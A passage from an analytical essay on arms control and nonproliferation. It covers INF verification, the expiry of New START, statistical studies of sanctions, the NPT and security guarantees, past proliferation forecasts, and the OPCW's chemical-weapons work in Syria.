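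In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators looked for inspection methods that would reveal less. The United States proposed permanent monitoring at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the gate was banned without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union might still hide some violations, but not enough to matter. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

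President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. The theory predicts open deals like this one when inspections seem fairly safe. Gorbachev wanted an agreement for economic and political reasons, and a sceptic could argue that this led him to see the inspections as harmless. But the negotiators kept arguing over verification after they had settled the other main terms, which suggests that the risk of inspections was a real obstacle.

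| Agreement | Main limit | How each side checked | Not limited | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tonnage of capital ships | Spies and the press | Numbers of cruisers and submarines | Expired in 1936, after Japan gave notice |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Warheads per missile, bombers | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defence sites | Satellites | Laboratory research | US withdrew in 2002 |
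| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of medium range | Inspectors and satellites | Missiles on ships and aircraft | US withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range launchers and deployed warheads | Inspectors, data exchanges and satellites | Stored warheads and short-range weapons | Expired in 2026 |

Coe and Vaynman chose Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War because these cases differ in period, weapons and type of state. If the trade-off appears in all three, it is not limited to nuclear weapons or dictatorships. The two pairs of Cold War negotiations are more demanding tests because in each pair the same two states first failed to agree and later succeeded, though other things besides monitoring also changed in between.

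These cases cannot show how often the trade-off prevents agreement. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in them account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and infer that the trade-off explains a substantial portion of all failures to reach agreement. But that figure measures spending, and it includes all the spending in a race even if the trade-off blocked only one of many proposals. A sample of failed negotiations, including obscure ones, would give a better estimate.

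### Agreement without trust

Monitoring problems change slowly, so they cannot easily explain why rivals reach an agreement in one year and not another. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic political changes, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, make formal agreements more likely because they make a rival's future behaviour harder to predict.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 20 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 60 without inspections but 10 with them, because it finds out early. A state that sees only a 10 per cent chance of compliance expects to lose 7 even with inspectors, so it refuses to sign. If turmoil in the rival's government raises that estimate to 50 per cent, an agreement with inspectors is worth 5 to the state, while it would expect to lose 20 from one without them. Vaynman calls this path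 "risking", and it produces agreements with strict monitoring.

The other path, "hedging", starts when each state is nearly sure that the other will comply. If the chance of compliance is 95 per cent, an informal understanding without monitoring is worth 16. If the chance falls to 70 per cent, the understanding is worth −4. Exchanging reports that halve the loss from cheating would raise the value of restraint to 5, so the two states replace their informal understanding with a written agreement.

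The INF Treaty is her example of risking. Neither side trusted the other, but each had become less sure that the other would cheat. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

Vaynman catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Vaynman's book also covers India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt, so the theory depends less on superpower cases. Political change is so common, however, that almost any agreement will follow a new minister's appointment or a lost election. The important comparison is therefore between turbulent and quiet years, including years without an agreement. The theory predicts only an average effect, because turmoil can make an enemy look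 promising but can also make a trusted partner look dangerous.

### The case against arms control

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails when states most need it. Rivals who might fight each other will not give up their best weapons, and a treaty that is easy to sign because they have stopped quarrelling gains them little. On this view, the INF Treaty resulted from the end of the Cold War and did little to bring it about.

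Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds that agreements bind the more law-abiding side. She argues that the United States obeys both the text and the supposed spirit of a treaty, while its adversaries ignore whatever becomes inconvenient. She notes that Soviet warheads grew in number and lethality after the 1972 agreements, and that no rival reciprocated when Washington stopped nuclear testing and delayed modernising its forces after the Cold War. She observes that the American withdrawal from the missile defence treaty in 2002 did not set off an immediate arms race. That same year, the United States and Russia signed a treaty reducing their deployed warheads.

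Some of the record supports her. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the missile defence treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and stayed in it for another five years. But the growth in warheads after 1972 is poor evidence of bad faith, because SALT I did not limit warheads and the United States was adding them too. Egel and Vaynman also point out that the Krasnoyarsk violation did not stop the superpowers from negotiating the INF Treaty and then START I.

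A treaty can be worth having even if one side cheats a little and war remains possible. It should be judged against what the same rivals would have built, and known about each other, without it. By that test, the naval treaties saved money for a decade even though they did not prevent the Second World War. Egel and Vaynman make a similar argument about the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over Russia and, despite Russian violations, gave Washington useful information on Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. However, defenders of arms control have to estimate the unrestrained competition, and they may exaggerate it, crediting a treaty with savings when neither side wanted more weapons.

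Gray's argument implies that arms limits should collapse once relations turn hostile. New START is a useful test because the United States and Russia signed it in 2010, during a thaw that ended when Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

### The end of New START

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use. According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the treaty also provided for 18 inspections a year and data exchanges every six months. A joint commission met to settle disputes.

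Most of the treaty's verification had stopped before it expired on 5 February 2026, so the expiry mainly removed the numerical caps. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (TRT World, *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*). In 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind.

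Russia seems to have respected those caps, or come very close. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites American compliance reports that found no large-scale activity above the limits, though Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number in parts of 2024. This counts against both Gray and Dodge, since the limits outlasted the thaw by twelve years and roughly held even without inspectors. Russia's compliance is weaker evidence that the treaty restrained either country, because both had planned their new forces around its limits and may not have wanted to exceed them.

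In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. Six days later Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American officials wanted a deal that also covered Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

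Both countries could quickly expand their deployed arsenals. The Federation estimates that the United States could load several hundred bombs and cruise missiles onto bombers within days or weeks, and realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double, although the Federation considers that highly unlikely.

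A replacement for New START without inspectors would have the same problem as SALT I. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the powers could make their launchers and bombers easier for satellites to count, but satellites are much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile. American intelligence could judge only that Russia "may have" exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. Adding warheads is the fastest way to expand an arsenal, so a cap on launchers alone would prevent a slow build-up better than a sudden one.

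### Two rivals and three

Equal limits are an obvious compromise between two powers, but three powers may make demands that no set of limits can satisfy. Suppose that the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China together, because it might have to fight both, while Russia insists on matching the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. This conflict disappears if each power wants only enough warheads to retaliate, because it then doesn't need a particular ratio to the others. Trump came close to this view in a Fox News interview on the morning of the Shenzhen summit in November. He said that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but added that deep cuts would be hard for him.

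A common ceiling near the present American level of about 5,000 warheads would allow China to build thousands more, while one near China's level of about 620 would require the United States and Russia to scrap most of their weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he would cut 2,000 warheads. Even after that cut, the United States would have about five times as many as China.

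Each additional power also brings its own disputes to the talks. Russia links arms control to American policy on Ukraine, and China links it to arms sales to Taiwan. Russia has also demanded that talks cover the British and French arsenals, which would raise the number of parties from three to five. Egel and Vaynman think three-way talks are worth exploring because three states are few enough to reward and punish each other directly, but they warn that one state may reject terms the other two accept.

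At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States, China and Russia should jointly prevent nuclear proliferation, according to Xinhua's *Trump stresses responsibility of U.S., China, Russia for world peace, stability* (2026). Putin said their declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Like the superpowers in 1968, the three countries could work against further proliferation without first agreeing on their own arsenals. But an open arms race among them would give other governments a better excuse to resist new restrictions.

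The naval treaty of 1922 shows that more than two powers can agree on arms limits if some accept lower limits than others. Its end shows that such an agreement is fragile when a rising power resents its lower limit. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT freeze their forces at their present size while they negotiate. A freeze would let them postpone arguing over ratios, but it would preserve the existing ones, and China has as much reason to object to that as the Soviet Union had in 1964.

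## Statistical studies and the record of forecasts

Treaties between great powers are too few and too varied for useful statistics. Decisions about whether to build nuclear weapons are easier to count, because nearly every country has in effect faced that choice every year since 1945. Researchers therefore treat each country in each year as one observation, called a country-year. They ask whether states with, for example, a protector or a treaty obligation seek nuclear weapons more often than states without one.

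States start nuclear weapons programmes so rarely that it is hard to study them statistically. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) uses data on 6,198 country-years between 1954 and 2000. The rates it reports imply only 15 new weapons programmes, about one per 413 country-years, so a study's findings can depend on a few cases.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

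American sanctions appear ineffective if one counts only the cases in which Washington imposed them. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* finds that they ended a programme already under way in three of 22 attempts, about 14 per cent, according to a review in the forum by Saunders and colleagues. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller had already attributed the low success rate to a selection effect. Suppose 20 states want a bomb. Sixteen depend on American trade, aid or troops and would stop if Washington cut these off, while the other four would carry on. If sanctions came as a surprise, all 20 would start programmes, 16 would stop, and the success rate would be 80 per cent. But if Washington announced the penalty in advance and everyone believed it, the 16 would never start. Sanctions would fall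 only on the other four and stop none of them, so the success rate would be zero, although the threat had prevented 16 programmes.

If one of the 16 wrongly thought that Washington was bluffing, it would start a programme, suffer sanctions and stop, and the success rate would be one in five. South Korea and Taiwan fit this pattern because they began their programmes before Congress passed the 1970s laws that made the threat of sanctions believable. Sanctions can also work if they hurt more than the target expected, for example because many countries join in. Miller explains the concessions by Iraq and, for a time, Iran this way.

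A low success rate does not prove the argument, because ineffective sanctions would also have one. If the 16 had lost interest in the bomb, the record would look the same. Miller therefore analysed countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, taking account of how much each depended on the United States. He found that dependent states had been less likely to seek a bomb since the late 1970s, and that only isolated, inward-looking governments still sought one. A general loss of interest would not obviously affect dependent states more than others.

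Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) credits the threat of sanctions with most of this decline. That is harder to establish, because other things changed at nearly the same time. Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the forum, points out that the NPT took effect in 1970. Miller's statistical model compares the years before and after 1976, so an effect of the treaty could be mistaken for an effect of the American laws. Only six years separate the two dates, which leaves little data to distinguish their effects. Miller did control for whether each country had ratified the treaty, and the pattern held. But the treaty may also have changed what every country expected its neighbours to do, including countries that had not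 joined.

Another reviewer, Jayita Sarkar, doubts that Washington had enough leverage, since its economic power over its European and Japanese allies was declining in the 1970s. Part of the drop may also have occurred simply because many of the most determined states had already started by 1980, leaving fewer to begin. Miller's comparison is good evidence that the threat of sanctions deterred some states, but weaker evidence that it caused most of the drop.

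His data also end in 2000, and the threat of sanctions may have become less effective since then. A state will give up a bomb to avoid sanctions only if it expects that to work. Suppose a bomb is worth 30 to a state and sanctions would do it 50 worth of harm. If the state is sure to avoid sanctions by abstaining, it will abstain, because building a bomb would mean a net loss of 20. But if it sees a 60 per cent chance of sanctions even without a bomb, abstaining means an expected loss of 30, and building becomes the better choice.

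In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller warns that Washington has undermined this assurance for three decades. Besides Iraq, Libya and the 2015 agreement with Iran, he cites a 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, North Korea secretly began an enrichment programme, and Washington then abandoned the deal.

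### Whether the treaty changes its members

States without nuclear ambitions are more likely to join the NPT, which makes its effect hard to measure. Suppose that 80 out of 100 countries have no interest in a bomb, 20 want one, and half of those 20 will start a programme whether or not they join the treaty. If all 80 uninterested countries join, along with 10 of the other 20, five of the 90 members will start programmes (about 6 per cent), compared with five of the 10 non-members (50 per cent). Non-members would be nine times as likely to start a programme, even though the treaty had no effect.

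CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* adds that one government may join the treaty sincerely and a later one may regret it. The new leaders may want a bomb but stay in the treaty because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. The treaty then restrains the country even though it joined willingly. Researchers cannot reliably distinguish such countries from those that never wanted a bomb, because every government has a reason to say it never wanted one. Unsurprisingly, earlier results conflict. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

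Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to solve the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They modelled how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that looked very similar. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

Matching of this kind corrects only for differences that researchers can measure, and they cannot measure a government's secret wish for a bomb. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, and notes that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Large hidden differences are plausible, however, because governments work hard to conceal such wishes. Given this study, the treaty probably restrains some members, but the true effect may be much smaller than the nearly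 sixfold gap.

Supporters of the treaty also point out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports. North Korea came close. It joined in 1985 but did not declare its reactors until 1992. By then, according to an IAEA analysis that Miller cites, it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Only four states have acquired the bomb since the treaty took effect, and only one of them, North Korea, worked on it while a member, so the record of acquisitions provides very little evidence about the treaty's effect.

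Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, calls the success of the nonproliferation regime surprising. An earlier working paper by Kaplow, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, suggests one way a treaty can strengthen itself. Each member complies as long as it expects enough others to comply, so a good record encourages further compliance. Cheating can spread in the same way. Suppose one state complies only if it expects at least 95 per cent of members to do so, and another only if it expects at least 90. If inspectors expose several cheats and expected compliance falls from 97 to 93 per cent, the first state starts to cheat. Its cheating lowers everyone's expectations further and may eventually push the second state to cheat too.

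Kaplow finds strong support for this pattern in data on violations of the nuclear rules. But several states may cheat in the same years because a smuggling network has opened or a regional war has begun, without reacting to one another. North Korea's departure from the treaty also did not set off a series of withdrawals. If Kaplow is right, Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison may also understate the treaty's effect, because countries outside the treaty are also safer when their neighbours comply.

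### Guarantees as reassurance and as a source of fear

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber 2013) combines a statistical comparison of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It finds that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek a bomb. Protected states are often the most endangered, which should make guarantees look less effective than they are, so the finding is fairly persuasive. But the bias could run the other way if protectors favour allies that have already decided against a bomb. A statistical link also cannot show whether an ally held back because it felt safe or because it feared losing its protector.

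The historical argument in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) supports the same conclusion. Monteiro and Debs find that only very powerful states and weak states without "ironclad" guarantees have judged the bomb essential to their security. This finding fits most of the nine nuclear-armed states, but it is hard to test unless researchers decide which guarantees were ironclad before looking at who built a bomb.

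*How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that a highly credible guarantee can also make allies fear that their protector will drag them into a nuclear war. They may then set limits on the alliance or build up their own forces, possibly including nuclear weapons. This could be true of some allies even if guarantees reduce proliferation on average. A great power therefore cannot assume that a more emphatic nuclear promise will reassure an ally more.

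### Does nuclear technology create the wish for a bomb?

Sanctions, treaties and guarantees mostly affect whether a state wants a bomb. Matthew Kroenig and Fuhrmann have studied whether access to technology also matters. Kroenig looked at "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs, and found that states that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that states with more of them were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states that received technical help with nuclear fuel from the IAEA were more likely to seek weapons, a result that Gartzke and Kroenig call strongly counterintuitive.

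Miller's 2017 study examines the narrower question of whether nuclear power stations make weapons programmes more likely. In country-years with a working power reactor, the chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.17 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent in other country-years. If reactors under construction are included, the figures are 0.51 per cent with a reactor and 0.20 per cent without. But countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrialised. Miller ran nine statistical models with different measures of nuclear energy and different controls, and none showed a clear effect. In one model, having a reactor built or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity raised them more than sevenfold. By his count, 28 countries with nuclear energy programmes did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009.

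These findings conflict less than they seem, because the studies measure different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) sought nuclear weapons. If a country signed its agreement before seeking weapons, its case supports Fuhrmann's argument, but Miller counts it as a weapons programme without nuclear energy. In Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's studies, the desire for weapons may also have led to the nuclear assistance, since a government that already wants a bomb has more reason to ask for technology. Miller tried to limit this problem by comparing each year's reactors with the following year's decision on weapons.

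Miller argues that nuclear energy makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder, because reactors attract spies and inspectors and make their owners dependent on foreign suppliers. In 2017, 31 countries were running nuclear power stations, but only 12 produced fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A state that wants to hide a weapons programme may therefore do better without a power station. In 1983 the CIA judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor, preferably a power reactor, but Iraq was secretly pursuing enrichment instead. If Miller is right, the link between nuclear energy and weapons is weak partly because of great-power restraint, and it might grow stronger if suppliers stopped attaching conditions.

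### What seventeen programmes can show

Miller's lower rate for countries with working reactors is based on a single case, Argentina. Pakistan started its weapons programme 11 months before its first power reactor began operating. If the reactor had opened two years earlier, the rate for countries with working reactors would have doubled to about 0.34 per cent, higher than the rate for countries without them.

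There is even less evidence on which states succeed in building a bomb. By the political scientist Christopher Way's count, 17 states have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954 and seven have acquired them. North Korea is hard to classify because a foreign consortium began building it a power reactor in 2002 but stopped the next year. The table shows how the success rates change depending on how one classifies North Korea and whether one uses Way's list of programmes or Philipp Bleek's.

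| List of programmes | North Korea counted as | Success with an energy programme | Success without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way | Without one | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Way | With one | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Bleek | Without one | 50% | 60% |
| Bleek | With one | 55% | 50% |

In the first row, the two success rates differ by about 7 percentage points. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 40 points in favour of states without an energy programme to 54 points in favour of states with one. The data are therefore compatible with nuclear energy being a serious handicap, a great help or irrelevant. The sample is too small for the lack of a significant effect to show that there is no effect.

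Small samples can also produce spurious effects. Researchers have reported more than 30 significant predictors of proliferation. If 30 irrelevant variables were tested at the usual 5 per cent threshold, one or two would look significant by chance, and trying different combinations would add more. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) retested the published predictors and found that few were robust or helped much in predicting cases. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan had warned in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) about how uncertain the underlying data are.

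The studies of sanctions, treaties and guarantees deserve somewhat more confidence than those of acquisition, because they can use every programme start and every year of abstention. But they draw on the same few programmes, so three studies that each find an effect are not independent confirmations. The effects may also overlap. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had American guarantees, depended on American trade and joined the treaty in the 1970s, so their abstention supports all three explanations.

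### Kennedy's warning and the intelligence estimates

Forecasts based on which countries could build a bomb were much too high. They should have been roughly right if restraint had little effect. At a press conference in March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also spoke of a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25. There were six nuclear powers in 1970 and seven in 1975.

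Kennedy's numbers described what could happen "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. The superpowers agreed on a partial ban that summer. A warning that prompts governments to act may prevent what it describes, so we cannot tell from his forecast how many states would have armed if nobody had tried to stop them.

Intelligence forecasts are a better test, because analysts had less need to persuade the public. In the forum on *Stopping the Bomb*, Fuhrmann quotes a CIA memorandum of 24 May 1957 that considered six countries:

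| Country | Forecast in 1957 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | A weapons programme within about a year | First test in 1960 |
| Sweden | A programme around 1961 | Explored the option but built no bomb |
| West Germany | Almost certain to follow France | No bomb |
| China | Almost certain to seek weapons within a decade | First test in 1964 |
| Japan | Would probably do the same as China | No bomb |
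| Israel | Might in time obtain material from France or its own reactors | Bomb by about 1967 |

The CIA was right about France, China and Israel. Two of its three errors, West Germany and Japan, were allies that relied on American protection. This fits the view that guarantees and pressure worked, although six countries are too few to prove it. Sweden, the third error, was neutral and gave up the idea of building nuclear weapons without a formal guarantee, so protection cannot explain all three errors.

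The analysts also overestimated how far one country's bomb would drive others to build their own. Another American estimate, in July 1958, expected strong pressure in Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands to join in if France and West Germany decided to produce nuclear weapons. France went ahead, but West Germany did not. Andrew Coe, in the same forum, infers that these domino effects must be modest, since the United States could still stop most other states after Britain, France, China, Israel and India had the bomb. But the United States tightened its policy after the Chinese and Indian tests because it feared that other states would follow, and this may have kept some from doing so.

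Official forecasts changed with the latest news. Julia Macdonald notes that American intelligence analysts were fairly relaxed about a chain reaction of proliferation shortly before China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974, but much more pessimistic after each. They had considered the consequences of both tests in advance, so the change probably came more from shock than from new information about other countries. Pessimism lasted well beyond the Cold War. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences found little reason for optimism in recent commentary, which cited smugglers, poorly guarded nuclear material and the arms race in South Asia. Yet the number of nuclear-armed states has stayed at nine since 2006.

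Estimates of particular secret programmes often erred in the opposite direction. American intelligence learned of Israel's programme a few years late and tended to underestimate its progress through the 1960s. It detected a North Korean reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, but did not conclude that the country was seeking a bomb until 1989. Analysts expected too many countries to seek the bomb, but were slow to notice some that did. Noticing late is the more dangerous error for great powers trying to restrain a technology, because it leaves them less time to act.

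### Restraint, weak demand or bad management

In *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?* (Project Syndicate, 2024), Joseph Nye credits policy for the gap between the two dozen nuclear-armed states Kennedy predicted and today's nine. A book that Amadae, Miller and colleagues discuss argues that the American-led nonproliferation regime did more than any other factor to keep the number in single digits, and warns that the regime could collapse as American power declines.

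Forecasters may instead have mistaken the ability to build a bomb for the wish to have one. Of the 28 countries with nuclear energy programmes that never pursued weapons, only four even explored the idea, according to Way's data: Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. The 28 include countries in dangerous places, such as Finland and Cuba. To most of these governments, a bomb may have looked expensive, risky and of little use.

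Weak demand can itself be a result of successful restraint, however. A security guarantee makes a bomb less necessary, and a believable threat of sanctions may keep a government from seriously considering one. Japan's lack of a weapons programme can therefore be evidence of both weak demand and American influence. Countries without a protector are more informative. Switzerland and Yugoslavia explored building a bomb and stopped, although neither had a superpower's guarantee, which suggests that Kennedy's forecast would have been too high even with much less American effort.

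A third explanation, from Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), is that many programmes fail by themselves. By his count, all seven states that launched dedicated weapons programmes before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames the management of the later programmes, which were mostly in countries with weak institutions, where rulers bullied their scientists, demanded quick results and appointed loyalists. If he is right, great powers have taken credit for failures that would have happened anyway, and an attack or a harsh threat may even help a failing programme by rallying its scientists.

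The early record is less perfect on Way's list, which includes Australia and Egypt. Both began before 1970 and failed, so Hymans's contrast depends partly on what counts as a dedicated programme. His theory explains Libya, which bought centrifuge parts for years without mastering them, better than it explains South Korea or Taiwan, which had capable engineers and stopped under American pressure. Pakistan and North Korea succeeded despite weak institutions or a domineering ruler. The slower pace after 1970 also coincides with tighter export controls. A programme that has to buy parts through smugglers will suffer delays and faulty equipment even under good managers, so some of what Hymans attributes to bad management may be the effect of restraint.

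## Comparison with chemical and biological weapons, missiles and drones

Nuclear weapons need a scarce material, are uniquely destructive, and have had the great powers' attention for eighty years. The nuclear record alone therefore cannot show which of these factors has kept the number of nuclear-armed states low. Chemical and biological weapons, missiles and drones combine these factors differently, so comparing them with nuclear weapons may help to separate the causes.

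### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the label with two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on physical appearance, on whether soldiers and civilians develop and deploy the technology differently, and on how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

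Inspectors must look more closely to detect cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Inspection also poses a greater security risk when the technology is widely used, because inspectors checking one weapon will see much else. These two variables therefore help explain how severe the transparency–security trade-off is for each technology.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
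|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets after 1970. The superpowers could limit missiles without inspectors. | Combat aircraft. A 1990 treaty limited them in Europe, but restricted when and where inspectors could go. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Plants that make nuclear fuel. States accept intrusive inspections, which reveal little about their other forces. | Satellites after 1970. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. |

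A technology can change category. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make the missile limits of 1972 possible after the failure of 1964. But American satellites were improving and the Soviet Union was catching up in missiles during the same years, so the effect of this change alone is hard to measure.

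By contrast, anti-satellite weapons proved hard to ban because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, but the Americans refused because they regarded it as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to pose the same problems. For such technologies they suggest rules on behaviour instead of possession, although governments could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

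They tested the theory on 24 technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category. By their own coding, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theory predicts only "modest" prospects for technologies with one of the two problems, so both the failed rocket talks of 1964 and the successful nuclear inspections count in its favour.

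Vaynman and Volpe also code chemical and modern biological technology the same way: each has few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they group chemical weapons with nuclear technology and biological weapons with satellites. Their two variables therefore cannot explain why chemical weapons have an inspectorate and biological weapons do not.

### Chemical weapons

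Governments began by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons, which other states could observe. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using them in war but not producing them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also bans possessing chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

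Since 1997 the OPCW has verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons in its members' declared stockpiles. Eight states had declared stockpiles, according to NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. An American plant destroyed the last sarin-filled rocket on 7 July 2023. SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone* puts the original American stockpile at about 30,000 tonnes. Russia had about 40,000, so nearly all of the reduction came from two great powers destroying their own weapons.

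Checking the chemical industry is harder than verifying the destruction of a stockpile. In 2025 inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at plants making chemicals that are not on the convention's three lists of controlled chemicals. Chemical companies had lobbied for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. A member may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

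Syria was the hardest test. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with Washington on a plan to remove the country's chemical arsenal, and Syria joined the convention. About 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons left the country, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*. That was less than 2 per cent of the stockpiles that the convention's members had declared worldwide, but the operation is among the best examples since the Cold War of rival powers jointly disarming an ally of one of them.

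The cooperation did not last. Syria had hidden part of its programme and kept using chemical weapons, often chlorine, which it could legally own for purposes such as water treatment. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW body that identified the attackers, as it later did with the panel on North Korea. The OPCW set up its own team, which is still reporting. In January 2026 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

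Inspectors had doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014 but could not examine many suspected sites until President Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that by March inspectors had settled only 7 of 26 open questions, and that more than 100 sites might be involved. In January they went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone, reportedly scrapped a month earlier. In August they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), written for the state news agency.

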